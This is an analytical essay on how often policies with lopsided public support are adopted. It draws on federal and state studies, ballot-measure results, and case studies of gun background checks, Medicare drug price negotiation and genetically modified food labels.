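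One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues, and the advantage helped defenders of existing policy more than challengers. Policy changed on one of the seven issues where defenders had far more. It changed on five of the twelve where challengers did, or 42 percent, almost the same rate as in the whole sample. Baumgartner and colleagues say that the wealthy side tends to win in such cases, but the challengers' results don't support that.

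Money has a modest effect in their statistical models, which measure each side's advantage as its own resources minus its opponents'. When a defender's advantage rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile, its estimated chance of keeping existing policy for two years rose from 76 to 94 percent. For challengers, the same shift raised the estimated chance of some change from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, neither effect was statistically significant at the usual level.

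Baumgartner and colleagues found no relationship between a side's success and its number of allies on *Fortune*'s Power 25 list, while the balance of lobbies did predict adoption in the Gilens data. A difference in measurement helps to reconcile these findings. Gilens's index subtracts the opponents, but the count of allies ignores them, even though Power 25 groups opposed each other on 17 of the issues. Similarly, the total lobbying budgets of AI companies matter less than how they compare with those of their opponents.

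The president made more difference than any lobby. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was. Policy changed significantly within four years on 8 of the 12 issues where the administration actively wanted change, and on 3 of the 18 where it defended existing policy. Administrations may choose fights they expect to win, so some of this gap probably reflects their judgment rather than their power.

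A sample of lobbying fights leaves out popular proposals that no organized group is pursuing, and those could easily do worse than the ones it includes. At the time, Americans told Gallup that the country's most important problems included crime, the economy and education, but the lobbyists were working mostly on health, the environment, transportation, banking and similar matters. None of the 98 issues concerned raising the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits.

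### Quiet politics

Many of these fights drew little public attention, and the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business does best under those conditions. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules. Legislators and reporters relied on the expertise of corporate managers, who also sat on the informal committees that shaped much of the policy. The managers mostly got what they wanted. When voters start paying attention to an issue, Culpepper argues, politicians can win votes by taking on business, and expertise and lobbying lose much of their influence. On this account, a lopsided majority has little effect on policy until the public pays attention to the issue.

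Baumgartner and colleagues did not set out to test this, but they measured how much attention each issue received.

| Salience | Issues | Policy changed within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| High | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| Very high | 7 | 4 (57%) |

They report no statistically significant relationship. The pattern is still suggestive, since policy changed on 33 percent of the issues in the lower two groups and 56 percent in the upper two. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time if the split had been chosen in advance. It wasn't, so the result deserves less weight than that figure suggests. Attention may also follow change instead of causing it, because reporters cover bills that look likely to pass.

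Business does not always lose when policy changes on a salient issue, either. The four very salient issues on which policy changed were trade with China, the Medicare drug benefit, the No Child Left Behind education law and the 2002 farm bill. Many business interests backed the China trade bill, and drug companies and health insurers supported the president's plan for the drug benefit. Both sides in these fights were large and well connected, and three former presidents joined the winning side on China trade.

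Mark Smith, another political scientist, offers a better test because he looked at issues on which business is united. According to Baumgartner and colleagues' summary of his work, the US Chamber of Commerce largely failed to get what it wanted. Its members range from small shops to large corporations in every industry, so it can take a strong position only on issues that affect nearly all of them, such as labor law, workplace safety or the cost of health care. These issues, on which business is most united, also meet the most resistance, because they bring out unions, consumer groups and environmentalists and tend to divide the parties.

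Smith's finding fits Culpepper's prediction, but it does not isolate the effect of attention. Attention, organized opposition and party conflict all rise together on issues that unite business, so any of them could explain why the Chamber lost. The kind of opponent mattered in the 98 fights. Business beat unions on nine of the eleven issues where they were on opposite sides, but won nine of sixteen against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations.

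Public attention gives politicians a reason to oppose business, but whether they act on it also depends on which party is in power. Unions had pressed for years for broad rules to protect workers from physical strain, and the Clinton administration issued them shortly after the November 2000 election. Business groups were furious and united, and within months the new Republican government revoked the rules before they took effect. The issue was among the most controversial in the sample, yet business won because the people in office had changed.

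Burstein's sample shows that low salience does not guarantee business a victory in Congress. When neither voters nor lobbyists take much interest in a bill, Congress usually does not act on it. Inaction helps companies that want to avoid regulation, but not those that need a new law, such as the telephone companies.

### The 43 percent figure after these studies

None of these samples can replace the 43 percent figure, because none reports an adoption rate for proposals with 80 percent support. They do limit what the figure can describe, which is the chance that an idea prominent enough for a pollster to ask about is adopted by any route. A single bill containing that idea has a much smaller chance. If 20 bills in four years contain versions of the same popular idea, and the idea has a 43 percent chance of passing in exactly one of them, the average bill's chance is about 2 percent, close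 to the rate for all bills in the 118th Congress.

The selection problem matters less for a forecast that starts from a poll. When a poll shows 80 percent support for a rule, a pollster has already chosen to ask about that rule, so a sample of polled proposals is a reasonable reference class. It would be a poor one for the thousands of bills that pollsters have never asked about.

If, as Barabas's result suggests, support has little effect on outcomes once researchers start from the national agenda, then 80 percent support should barely move a forecast from the 33 percent rate for all polled proposals. Burstein's result suggests that support should affect the forecast more when a proposal holds the public's attention. A forecaster who finds both partly convincing could start with a 33 to 43 percent chance that a popular, polled proposal is adopted within four years, and then consider whether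 the administration supports it, who is organized against it and whether it divides the parties.

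## Thirty-nine policies in fifty states

A popular proposal should pass more often in the states than in Congress, because most states have fewer veto points. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) compared estimates of public opinion in each state with the laws in force in 2008, covering 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education, health care and law enforcement. State law matched the majority's view 48 percent of the time, slightly less often than would be expected by chance.

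### From national polls to state opinion

Pollsters rarely survey every state on the same question. A national poll of 1,000 people reaches about 20 in an average state and perhaps two in Wyoming, far too few to measure opinion there. Lax and Phillips instead estimated opinion in each state with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). *The democratic deficit on salient issues* (Hare and Monogan, 2018) uses MRP to repeat part of their study with 2014 data, and it illustrates how the method works.

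Hare and Monogan first built a statistical model that predicted an individual's answer to a question from race, sex, age and education, together with facts about the person's state, such as the last presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives. They fitted the model to all 1,000 respondents at once, so the estimate for a state with two respondents also drew on the answers of similar people elsewhere. They then used the model to predict support for every type of person in every state, for example white women in their thirties with a college degree in Ohio. Each state's estimate was the average of these predictions, weighted by the number of such people in the state according to census data. If 60 percent of a state's residents had predicted support of 70 percent and the rest had predicted support of 80 percent, the estimate for the state would be 74 percent.

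MRP works best with strong state-level predictors, and it can miss local peculiarities. Such errors do little harm to a measure of congruence, which depends only on which side has the majority. Matsusaka (2010) notes in *Popular Control of Public Policy* that an error in his own estimates matters only if it is large enough to flip the majority. If true support is 75 percent, an estimate of 85 percent leads to the same conclusion. Errors of that size matter more when the question is how large a majority a policy needs.

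### The bar for medical marijuana

Large majorities were only a little more likely than small ones to have the law they wanted. State law matched the majority 52 percent of the time when at least 60 percent of residents were on one side, and 57 percent of the time when at least 70 percent were. The first group includes the second, so the rate for majorities between 60 and 70 percent must have been below 52 percent.

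Lax and Phillips nevertheless describe state policy as highly responsive to opinion, and medical marijuana shows how both findings can be true. States with more support were more likely to allow it, but a state needed about 70 percent support to have an even chance of doing so. If states simply followed the majority, that threshold would have been 50 percent. A state with 60 percent support would probably still have banned it.

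Hare and Monogan estimated that by 2014 a majority in every state favored medical marijuana, with average support of 74 percent. Only 23 states allowed it, 18 years after California became the first. States with more support were more likely to allow it, as 16 of the 18 most supportive states did, compared with 7 of the other 32. But if 70 percent support had still been enough for an even chance of having the law, well over half the states should have had it by then. The support needed for an even chance had apparently not fallen, although surveys can easily differ by a few points. Marijuana was also illegal under federal law, which may have made legislators more cautious about it than about other popular policies.

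Across the 39 policies in the original study, the share of states whose law matched the majority ranged from 6 to 86 percent. The average of 48 percent is therefore a poor guide to any one policy, and a forecaster would want to know why policies differ.

### Why 57 percent is not an adoption rate

The 57 percent figure covers state laws in force at one date, whenever they passed, so it doesn't show how long a majority had to wait. The 43 percent federal adoption rate in the Gilens data includes only policies adopted within four years. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that lopsided majorities succeed more often in the states.

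The state figure also counts majorities that wanted no law. The table shows how much this matters by restating Hare and Monogan's results for seven policies in 2014 according to whether residents wanted each policy.

| Policy | Average support | States where a majority wanted it | States that had it | States where law matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching some students in their native language | 16% | 0 | 10 | 80% |
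| Driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants | 27% | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| Public health insurance for children in a family of four earning $60,000 | 52% | 32 | 27 | 66% |
| Medical marijuana | 74% | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| Requiring employers to check immigration status with E-Verify | 86% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| In-state college tuition for children of undocumented immigrants | 63% | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| Doctor-assisted suicide | 61% | 44 | 5 | 22% |

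State law matched the majority in 52 percent of the 350 combinations of state and policy. A majority wanted the policy in 226 of them, and the state had it in 85 of those, or 38 percent. In the other 124, a majority did not want the policy, and the state did not have it in 98 of those, or 79 percent. These rates are close to the 38 and 75 percent in the federal data.

The gap is just as wide among the lopsided opinions in the table. On average, 74 percent of a state's residents wanted medical marijuana and 86 percent wanted E-Verify, and states had these policies in 42 of 100 cases. Residents opposed native-language teaching and driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants by similar margins, and states went without them in 80 of 100 cases. The 42 percent happens to be close to the federal 43 percent, but the state figure has no time limit and covers only two policies. It still suggests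 that 57 percent is too high for a majority that wants something new.

E-Verify is the oddest case in the table. It had the most support of the seven policies, yet the 19 states that required it were scattered across the range of opinion, from the most supportive to the least. Hare and Monogan don't explain this. Business groups that rely on immigrant workers are an obvious possible explanation, but the data include no test of it.

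### Attention, legislatures and lobbies

Lax and Phillips found that three factors most influenced how well policy followed opinion: the salience of the issue, the professionalism of the legislature and term limits. They measured salience by counting *New York Times* stories on each topic. The law was more likely to match the majority on issues with more coverage, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict. A professional legislature, such as California's, has long sessions, full-time salaries and staff, while a part-time one may meet for only a few months. Policy followed opinion more closely in states with professional legislatures and in states with term limits for legislators.

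Lax and Phillips used an existing list of the most powerful interest groups in each state and coded whether these groups would favor the liberal or the conservative side of each policy. Powerful groups, like the party in power, affected the direction of the mismatches more than the number. A state with strong conservative lobbies had more policies to the right of its public and fewer to the left, so the total changed little. For a forecaster, the side a lobby takes on the proposal in question matters more than its effect on the average state. On the seven policies in 2014, Hare and Monogan found that opposition from powerful groups made the majority less likely to get its way. The 2008 estimate for the same policies was in the same direction but was not statistically reliable.

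Lax and Phillips conclude that policy is overresponsive to ideology and party, so that liberal states have laws to the left of their residents and conservative states have laws to the right. Hare and Monogan find that a majority is less likely to prevail when its position conflicts with the general ideology of the state's government. In 2014, it was also less likely to prevail when its position conflicted with how the state's voters described their own ideology. When most people in a conservative state favor a liberal proposal, legislators often follow the state's general ideology instead.

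Hare and Monogan also found a coding error in the earlier data that reversed a measure of partisan opposition to the majority. After they corrected it, legislatures controlled by the party that would normally oppose the majority's position were somewhat more likely to adopt it, holding the government's ideology constant. They suggest that parties strategically give way on popular issues. They also warn that party and ideology are so closely correlated (0.81 in 2014) that the model may not reliably separate their effects, so this result is shaky.

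### Delay or denial

State policy seems to match majority opinion only slightly more often as issues age. Some mismatches are expected at any given time, because laws take time to pass. If delay explained most of them, policies that had been on the agenda for a long time should match opinion much more often than recent ones. Lax and Phillips found a match 50 percent of the time on older issues and 46 percent on newer ones.

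A weakness of the comparison is that it uses different issues instead of following the same ones over time. Pollsters stop asking about questions that states have settled, so the older issues in a sample are disproportionately the ones that proved hard to settle. The comparison would therefore understate how much policy catches up with public opinion.

Hare and Monogan followed the same seven policies from 2008 to 2014, a period when health care and immigration were getting more attention. *New York Times* coverage of the health policies rose by 35 percent and coverage of the immigration policies by 26 percent. The match between law and opinion rose from 42 percent to 52 percent. The size of the majority did not predict which states had the policy their residents wanted in either year, but states with more lopsided majorities were more likely to change their laws, or keep them, to suit the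 public between those years.

This is the most direct evidence that lopsided majorities have an advantage in the states, and it is thin. The estimated effect of majority size barely passes a one-tailed significance test, which is an easier standard than the usual one. The study covers only two dates and includes no issues that lost attention, so it can't show that attention caused the improvement, as Hare and Monogan acknowledge. Some of the change also came from shifts in public opinion. Average support for assisted suicide rose from 49 to 61 percent in eight years, and since few states legalized it, the match between opinion and policy on that issue got worse. Support for insuring children in families earning $60,000 rose from 36 to 52 percent in seven years, probably because the question kept the same dollar figure while inflation made it a more modest income.

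*Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw, 2017) covers a much longer period, from 1936 to 2014. Its data set contains about 1.5 million people's answers on more than 300 policy issues, according to MIT News' *People power*. Caughey and Warshaw combined the answers into estimates of how liberal each state's public was in each period. These estimates predicted later changes in how liberal the state's laws were, especially on social issues. Each change was small, and large shifts in policy built up over many years. The link between opinion and policy was stronger after 1972 and stronger outside the South.

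Their method measures the general direction of a state's laws, so it can't give the chance that one popular bill will pass. Their later book, *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), comes closer. According to a 2024 review, state policy matched the majority roughly 60 percent of the time across 72 issue areas. Steven Rogers, a political scientist at St. Louis University, put the figure at 59 percent in a 2023 interview with Grossmann, *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?*, and said it had risen by about three percentage points a decade. At that rate, going from 59 to 70 percent would take more than 35 years. The four-point gap between older and newer issues in Lax and Phillips equals about 13 years of change at the same rate, so the two studies may agree more than their tone suggests.

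In the same series of interviews, Warshaw blamed the slow pace on a very large status quo bias. He gave the expansion of Medicaid, which the 2010 health care law offered to the states, as an example of eventual success. It was controversial at first, and only some states adopted it. Others joined as it grew more popular, some through their legislatures and some through ballot initiatives. Virginia joined after the 2017 election, in which Democrats gained seats but did not win the legislature.

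Virginia also illustrates what Caughey and Warshaw call adaptation. Changes in party control explained only a fraction of the link between opinion and policy, so most of it must come from officials who stay in office and adjust. This seems to conflict with Matsusaka (2025), who found that legislators mostly followed their own ideology when it conflicted with their district's view. Both findings could hold because Matsusaka studied individual votes on laws that opponents had challenged, while Caughey and Warshaw studied decades of policy. If a few legislators gave way each year, the law could change substantially over time without a change in how the typical legislator votes.

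Rogers gives less weight to adaptation because he doubts that legislators have much to fear from voters. Between 2001 and 2020, about 35 percent of state legislators seeking reelection had no opponent in either the primary or the general election. Only 11 percent of voters could name their state representative. Warshaw replied that he also finds weak accountability, and that a small risk of losing may be enough to produce the slow response he observes. On either account, a lopsided majority in a state can't expect legislators' fear of the next election to bring quick results.

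### Whether ballot initiatives help

Ballot initiatives let voters bypass slow legislators, and the best evidence that they make a difference is Matsusaka's ten-issue comparison. In the simple comparison, law matched opinion 63.9 percent of the time in the 24 initiative states and 54.1 percent of the time in the others, a gap of about ten points. The advantage for initiative states is larger in regressions that allow for differences between issues, the size of the majority and several features of each state, including its region. A 2008 draft of *Popular Control of Public Policy* gives 17 to 19 percent, and the 2010 revision gives 18 to 19 percent.

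The type of initiative may also matter. Policy matched majority opinion 55 percent of the time in states where citizens could propose ordinary laws but not constitutional amendments, no more often than in states with no initiatives. It matched 66 percent of the time where citizens could propose both. A legislature can usually rewrite an ordinary law that voters have passed, but it can't change the constitution without asking them again. That could explain the difference, but few states allow only one type, and the difference was not statistically significant.

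Matsusaka also found that law matched opinion much more often when majorities were large. The match was 45 percent for majorities of 60 percent or less, 55 percent for those between 60 and 70 percent, and 78 percent for those above 90 percent. The rise is steeper than in Lax and Phillips, but it rests on only ten issues, and on several of them large majorities favored keeping a traditional rule. The highest match, 88 percent, was on same-sex marriage, which most residents in nearly every state opposed at the time and most states did not allow.

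Other studies have not consistently found this benefit from initiatives. Direct democracy is not among the strongest influences in Lax and Phillips, and Caughey and Warshaw found that it did not seem to affect how policy responded to opinion. Hare and Monogan compared the same seven policies in 2008 and 2014. Initiative states were significantly more likely to match the majority in 2008, but the estimated advantage in 2014 was a third of the size and could have been due to chance.

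Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Caughey and Warshaw test responsiveness, while Matsusaka tests congruence, and initiative states could be more congruent than the others without being more responsive. Matsusaka argues that studies of responsiveness can't compare how well different institutions serve the majority, because a measure of general ideology doesn't show which policy the public wants. This objection applies to Caughey and Warshaw, but not to Hare and Monogan, who also measured congruence.

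The choice of issues explains more. One of Matsusaka's ten issues was term limits for state legislators, which had the worst match, at 32 percent. Legislators have an obvious reason not to vote for term limits, and an initiative lets voters pass them without the legislature. When he removed term limits from the sample, the estimated effect of initiatives shrank, and its statistical significance became borderline in some versions of the model. The initiative thus seems to help a popular proposal most when the legislature is the obstacle. Where legislators are willing to act, as many have been on AI, it may make little difference to the odds.

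## Gun background checks and Medicare drug prices

For many years, polls have found about 80 to 90 percent support for requiring a background check on every gun sale and for letting Medicare negotiate prescription drug prices. Congress authorized the price negotiations in 2022, after federal law had forbidden them for 19 years. It has never required background checks on all gun sales, although 55 senators supported a version of that proposal in 2013.

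### The 2013 vote on background checks

Since the 1990s, federal law has required licensed gun dealers to check whether a buyer has a disqualifying record, such as a felony conviction. Private sellers, who often sell at gun shows or through online advertisements, don't have to. Pollsters usually ask whether people favor checks on all gun buyers, and 80 to 90 percent say yes.

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut. The following April, the Senate voted on a background check amendment by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican. It got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. According to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013), majority leader Harry Reid supported the amendment but voted no only so that he could call the vote again. Four Republicans voted for the amendment, and four Democrats besides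 Reid voted against it.

The amendment was narrower than the poll question. It covered sales at gun shows and over the internet but exempted private sales made in person (The Washington Times, 2013). This concession won over too few opponents. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, said in his office's *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013) that he would not support any attempt to infringe the Second Amendment. Brookings' *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013) blamed senators' fear of interest groups that spoke for about 10 percent of the public. The largest of those groups, the National Rifle Association, ran an advertisement thanking Kelly Ayotte, a New Hampshire Republican, for voting no, although The Nation cited a poll in which 81 percent of the state's voters supported the checks. Ayotte lost her seat in 2016 by about a thousand votes, a margin so small that almost any issue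 could have decided it.

In 2013, the background check proposal faced both the filibuster and a Republican-controlled House, which never took it up. After Democrats won control, the House passed bills for near-universal checks in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate voted on neither.

### The 2022 gun law and the states

Congress did pass a gun law, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, in June 2022, weeks after mass shootings at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Sixty-five senators voted for it, including 15 Republicans. The law requires a longer check, including juvenile records, for buyers under 21. It clarifies which sellers need a dealer's license, creates federal crimes for gun trafficking and for buying a gun on someone else's behalf, and pays for mental health services and state crisis programs. It does not require checks on all private sales,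 so a researcher recording whether Congress had adopted universal background checks would have to answer no.

The law did little to bring the parties together on further gun legislation. Pew Research Center (2022) found soon afterwards that 89 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans wanted Congress to pass more.

Several states moved sooner. Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware and New York passed universal checks within months of the Newtown shooting. By July 2016 eight states required checks on all sales, and ten others had partial versions, such as a permit requirement for handguns. The Brady Campaign (2019), which supports the checks, counted Nevada as the 21st state to cover private sales, a total that must include some partial laws. Those 21 states are 42 percent of all states, the same share as for medical marijuana and E-Verify in 2014. Virginia, New Mexico and Minnesota have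 since passed laws, while North Carolina repealed its handgun permit requirement in 2023.

### Background checks on the ballot

Supporters of background checks in three states took the issue directly to voters. Fortune (2016) reported that in Maine and Nevada they did so after Republican governors vetoed bills the legislatures had passed in 2013.

| Measure | First poll on the measure | Last poll | Yes vote | Raised by supporters | Raised by opponents |
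|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2014 | 72% | 64% | 59.3% | $11.3 million | $0.6 million |
| Nevada, 2016 | 66% | 54% | 50.4% | $19.8 million | $6.7 million |
| Maine, 2016 | 66% | 52% | 48.2% | $7.3 million | $1.3 million |

Support fell in all three states, even though supporters raised at least three times as much money as opponents. The drop is larger when measured from polls that asked a general question. Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)* cites a 2013 poll in which about 90 percent of Maine residents favored mandatory checks on all gun buyers. An MRP estimate from national surveys put support in Nevada at 86 percent.

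In Maine, support was 23 points lower in the first poll about the actual measure than in the general poll. It fell another 14 points by the last poll and 4 more on election day. The corresponding drops in Nevada were 20, 12 and 4 points. These comparisons mix different pollsters and years, and the polls include undecided voters while the results don't. But in both states, more than half of the gap between the general poll and the result appeared before the final months of the campaign.

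Even the narrow win in Nevada did not put the policy into effect. The measure required dealers to run the new checks through the FBI, which refused to run them. The state's Republican attorney general then declared the law unenforceable, according to Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)*. After Democrats won the governorship in 2018, the legislature assigned the checks to a state agency, and the checks began in January 2020, more than three years after the vote.

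### Why polls overstate support at the ballot box

Jonathan Robinson of the political data company Catalist and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw did the broadest study of this gap. They matched about 200 state ballot measures since 1958 with MRP estimates of opinion on the same subject. Robinson described the results to Grossmann (2022) in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*. The estimates correlated with the votes at 0.6 to 0.7, so they accounted for roughly 36 to 49 percent of the variation in results. Lopsided majorities shrank the most. Liberal measures for background checks and minimum wage increases did worse than polls suggested, and so did conservative measures requiring parental consent for abortion. The minimum wage measures usually passed anyway.

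One possible cause is agreement bias, the tendency of survey respondents to say yes to whatever a question proposes. It would inflate support for liberal and conservative ideas alike. But it can't explain everything, because Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling — but there's a catch*, notes that the polls also understated support for unpopular measures, when agreement bias should have overstated it. This evidence is thin, though, because about nine in ten of the measures had majority support in the polls.

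Morris also points out that polls sample all adults, who tend to be slightly more liberal than the people who vote. That could explain the shortfall for gun measures but not for parental consent.

Some people who support a policy in a poll may not realize that it would change the law. In a January 2016 survey by Yale researchers, 77 percent of Americans favored universal background checks, but 41 percent believed that federal law already required them. A ballot measure makes the change explicit. In *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) tested whether this matters by asking some respondents a standard question and others a version that stressed the change from current law. They surveyed about 3,000 people on health care and paid family leave in 2020, and about 6,000 people on four subjects of past ballot measures, including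 background checks, in 2022. The researchers concluded that status quo bias probably explains some but not all of the gap between issue polls and ballot results, and the effect did not always go in the expected direction. Robinson told Grossmann that the people who changed their answers were mostly unsure or only weakly in favor.

Ballot language can also reduce support. The Nevada ballot asked whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes" to prohibit certain transfers without a check by a licensed dealer. Mark Mellman, who polled for the measure's supporters, reports in *Mellman: Polls vs. initiative results* (2022) that support for the same measure varied by 25 points across the wordings his team tested. But the Maine measure lost even though its ballot question was much plainer and began by asking voters whether they wanted to require background checks.

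Opponents can also attack the details of a law, which a general poll question leaves out. In Nevada they argued that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would become a crime. Mellman says the measure exempted such loans but the attack moved votes anyway. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) attributes the no side's advantage to voters giving more weight to negative arguments, rather than to a habit of voting no when uninformed. The three gun measures fit this explanation only loosely. Support fell least in Washington, where opponents raised the least money, but it fell slightly more in Maine than in Nevada, even though opponents raised five times as much in Nevada.

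Campaigns also remind voters which party is on which side. *Vote on Question 3* (2016), a September poll of likely Maine voters, found that 92 percent of Hillary Clinton's supporters favored the measure, compared with 30 percent of Donald Trump's. Support was 41 percent among gun owners and 84 percent among everyone else. Mellman had warned the Nevada campaign that more than half the electorate were gun owners, Republicans or both, and that the measure would be in trouble if the vote became an expression of identity. These reminders may best explain the size of the gap on guns, because they would be expected to move support for a measure toward the state's usual partisan split.

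Ballot results can match the polls when voters know the issue and the question asks about the actual measure. The Fulcrum reports that a poll taken a month before Ohio's 2023 vote on abortion rights found 58 percent support, and the measure got 57 percent.

Mellman thinks ballot results are often poor measures of opinion on the underlying issue, and Robinson suspects that true support is somewhere between the polls and the votes. For a forecast, it matters more that members of Congress, like ballot voters, vote on detailed texts that opponents have attacked. A senator who expected 85 percent support for background checks to shrink to a close partisan split during a campaign would have been right in Maine and Nevada.

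### Nineteen years to drug price negotiation

The 2003 law that added a drug benefit to Medicare pays private insurers to provide it and barred the government from interfering in their price negotiations with drug companies. Drug companies had strongly supported that ban. Billy Tauzin, a House committee chairman who helped write the law, became head of PhRMA, the industry's main lobbying group, in 2005.

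Democrats tried to lift the ban on Medicare negotiating drug prices after they won control of Congress. The House passed a bill in January 2007, 255 to 170. In April, 55 senators voted to take up the Senate's version, five short of the 60 needed. In 2009 the Obama administration wanted the drug industry's support for its health care law, so it agreed to leave price negotiation out of the law in return for about $80 billion in savings from the companies.

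Public support stayed high throughout. Becker's Hospital Review's *9 strategies to lower drug costs as ranked by public support* summarizes a survey by the health policy research organization KFF in which 96 percent of Democrats and 92 percent of Republicans were in favor. In the fall of 2021, KFF asked about negotiating prices for both Medicare and private insurance, then presented the main arguments on each side and asked again. Support was 83 percent both before and after the arguments (KFF 2021), though among Republicans it slipped from 76 to 71 percent. Reading two short arguments is a much milder test than facing months of advertising, but support for background checks had fallen far more once pollsters described an actual measure.

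Even so, the bill nearly failed. Axios' *Poll* (2021) reported the same KFF results and noted that the proposal was in serious trouble with moderate Democrats. The party had 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so any one Democratic senator could stop it. It passed in August 2022 as part of the Inflation Reduction Act, with every Democratic senator in favor and every Republican opposed.

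### How the law changed on the way

Democrats reached agreement by narrowing the proposal. The bill the House passed in 2019 would eventually have covered at least 50 drugs a year, let private insurers pay the same prices, and capped those prices based on what other wealthy countries paid. The 2022 law applies only to Medicare. It started with 10 drugs, and the number added each year rises to 20. Medicare can select a drug only if it has no generic competitor and has been on the market for at least seven years, or 11 for drugs made from living cells. The new price takes effect about two years after selection.

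The law therefore does less than respondents favored in 2021, when the question included private insurance. Coders would probably still count the policy as adopted, because Medicare now negotiates prices. But under Gilens's four-year limit, it would count as adopted if the poll question was asked in 2019 and not if the same question was asked in 2010 or 2015.

The first 10 negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, and prices for 15 more drugs follow in January 2027. In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the program, announced prices for 13 drugs for 2028. *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028* (McCrear, 2026) reports estimated savings of $9.2 billion, or 45 percent. One of the 13 was a renegotiation, so the program has set prices for 37 different drugs. The latest group includes the first drugs that doctors administer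 to patients. *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a court order kept Botox out of the group. A Republican budget law in 2025 also widened the exemption for drugs that treat rare diseases.

Republicans in Congress voted unanimously against the program, and a Republican administration now runs it and takes credit for the savings. Status quo bias, which protected the ban on negotiation for 19 years, now favors keeping negotiation.

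### Why only one of them passed

Both proposals had failed in the Senate with almost the same number of votes. By 2022, unlike background checks, Medicare drug price negotiation could bypass the filibuster.

| Senate vote | In favor | Needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking up Medicare negotiation, 2007 | 55 | 60 | Failed |
| Manchin-Toomey background checks, 2013 | 54 | 60 | Failed |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, 2022 | 65 | 60 | Passed |
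| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 51 | Simple majority | Passed |
| Limit on insulin costs under private insurance, 2022 | 57 | 60 | Failed |

Reconciliation bills can include only provisions that change federal spending or revenue. Medicare pays for drugs, so negotiating their prices saves the government about $100 billion over ten years, by the official estimate. A rule on private gun sales has almost no effect on the budget, so it can't pass through reconciliation.

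The insulin vote is the clearest evidence that the 60-vote threshold mattered. On the day the Senate voted on the Inflation Reduction Act, it also voted on a proposal affecting the same industry, which would have limited what privately insured patients pay for insulin. Seven Republicans supported the proposal, and it got six more votes than the act. It failed because it did not qualify for reconciliation and so needed 60.

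The two proposals also faced different kinds of opponents. Drug companies spend more on federal lobbying than any other industry, but few voters would turn against a senator for lowering drug prices. The NRA could mobilize voters who might turn against a senator over guns. How much people care about an issue, and whether it would change their vote, can therefore matter as much as the size of a majority. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 voters favor background checks and 150 oppose them. If the issue would decide the vote of 4 percent of supporters and 30 percent of opponents, a senator who votes yes gains 34 votes and loses 45.

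Actual measures of intensity on guns show a smaller difference. The Trace (2022) cites a poll in which 45 percent of Republican-leaning voters and 40 percent of Democratic-leaning voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote. But the poll grouped people by party, and many Republicans favor background checks, so it doesn't show how strongly opponents of the checks felt. Location also matters. The four Democrats who opposed the 2013 amendment in earnest represented Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, where many voters own guns.

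Supporters of drug negotiation did not feel especially strongly about it either. Two years after it became law, KFF's *Allowing Medicare to Negotiate Drug Prices Remains Broadly Popular Among Voters* found that 85 percent of voters supported it and most did not know it had passed. Democratic leaders had made it a priority anyway, and few of their voters objected. President Obama had also made background checks a priority in 2013, but he still lost the votes of four Democratic senators and all but four Republicans.

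## Food labels and data privacy, where states legislated first

Supporters of a popular proposal often turn to the states when Congress doesn't act, as they did with gun background checks. State laws can then change what Congress does. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food in 2014, and two years later Congress replaced Vermont's rule with a weaker national one. California passed a general data privacy law in 2018 and 21 other states followed, but Congress was still debating a national law in 2026.

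### Four defeats at the ballot

Genetically modified crops carry DNA that scientists altered in a laboratory. They make up about 90 percent of the corn, soybean and sugar beet acreage in the United States, according to *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*, a Congressional Research Service report. People mostly eat them as oil, syrup and sugar in processed food. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration has held that these foods usually need no special label, but 93 percent of respondents in a January 2013 New York Times poll favored mandatory labels.

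Few people seem to have cared deeply about labels on genetically modified food. In a Rutgers University survey later that year, 73 percent favored mandatory labels when asked about them directly, but only 7 percent mentioned genetic modification when asked what was missing from food labels. In January 2015, a survey by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk found that 82 percent of Americans supported mandatory labels on genetically modified food, and 80 percent supported them on food containing DNA, which is in almost everything people eat.

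Food and seed companies opposed the labels, arguing that research had found no difference in safety and that a label would make shoppers doubt safe food. In May 2013 the Senate voted 71 to 27 against an amendment that would have allowed but not obliged states to require labels. Supporters of labeling also took the question to voters in four western states and lost each time.

| Measure | Yes vote | Raised by supporters | Raised by opponents |
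|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2012 | 48.6% | about $9 million | about $46 million |
| Washington, 2013 | 48.9% | about $8 million | about $22 million |
| Oregon, 2014 | 49.97% | about $8 million | about $21 million |
| Colorado, 2014 | 34.5% | about $1 million | about $17 million |

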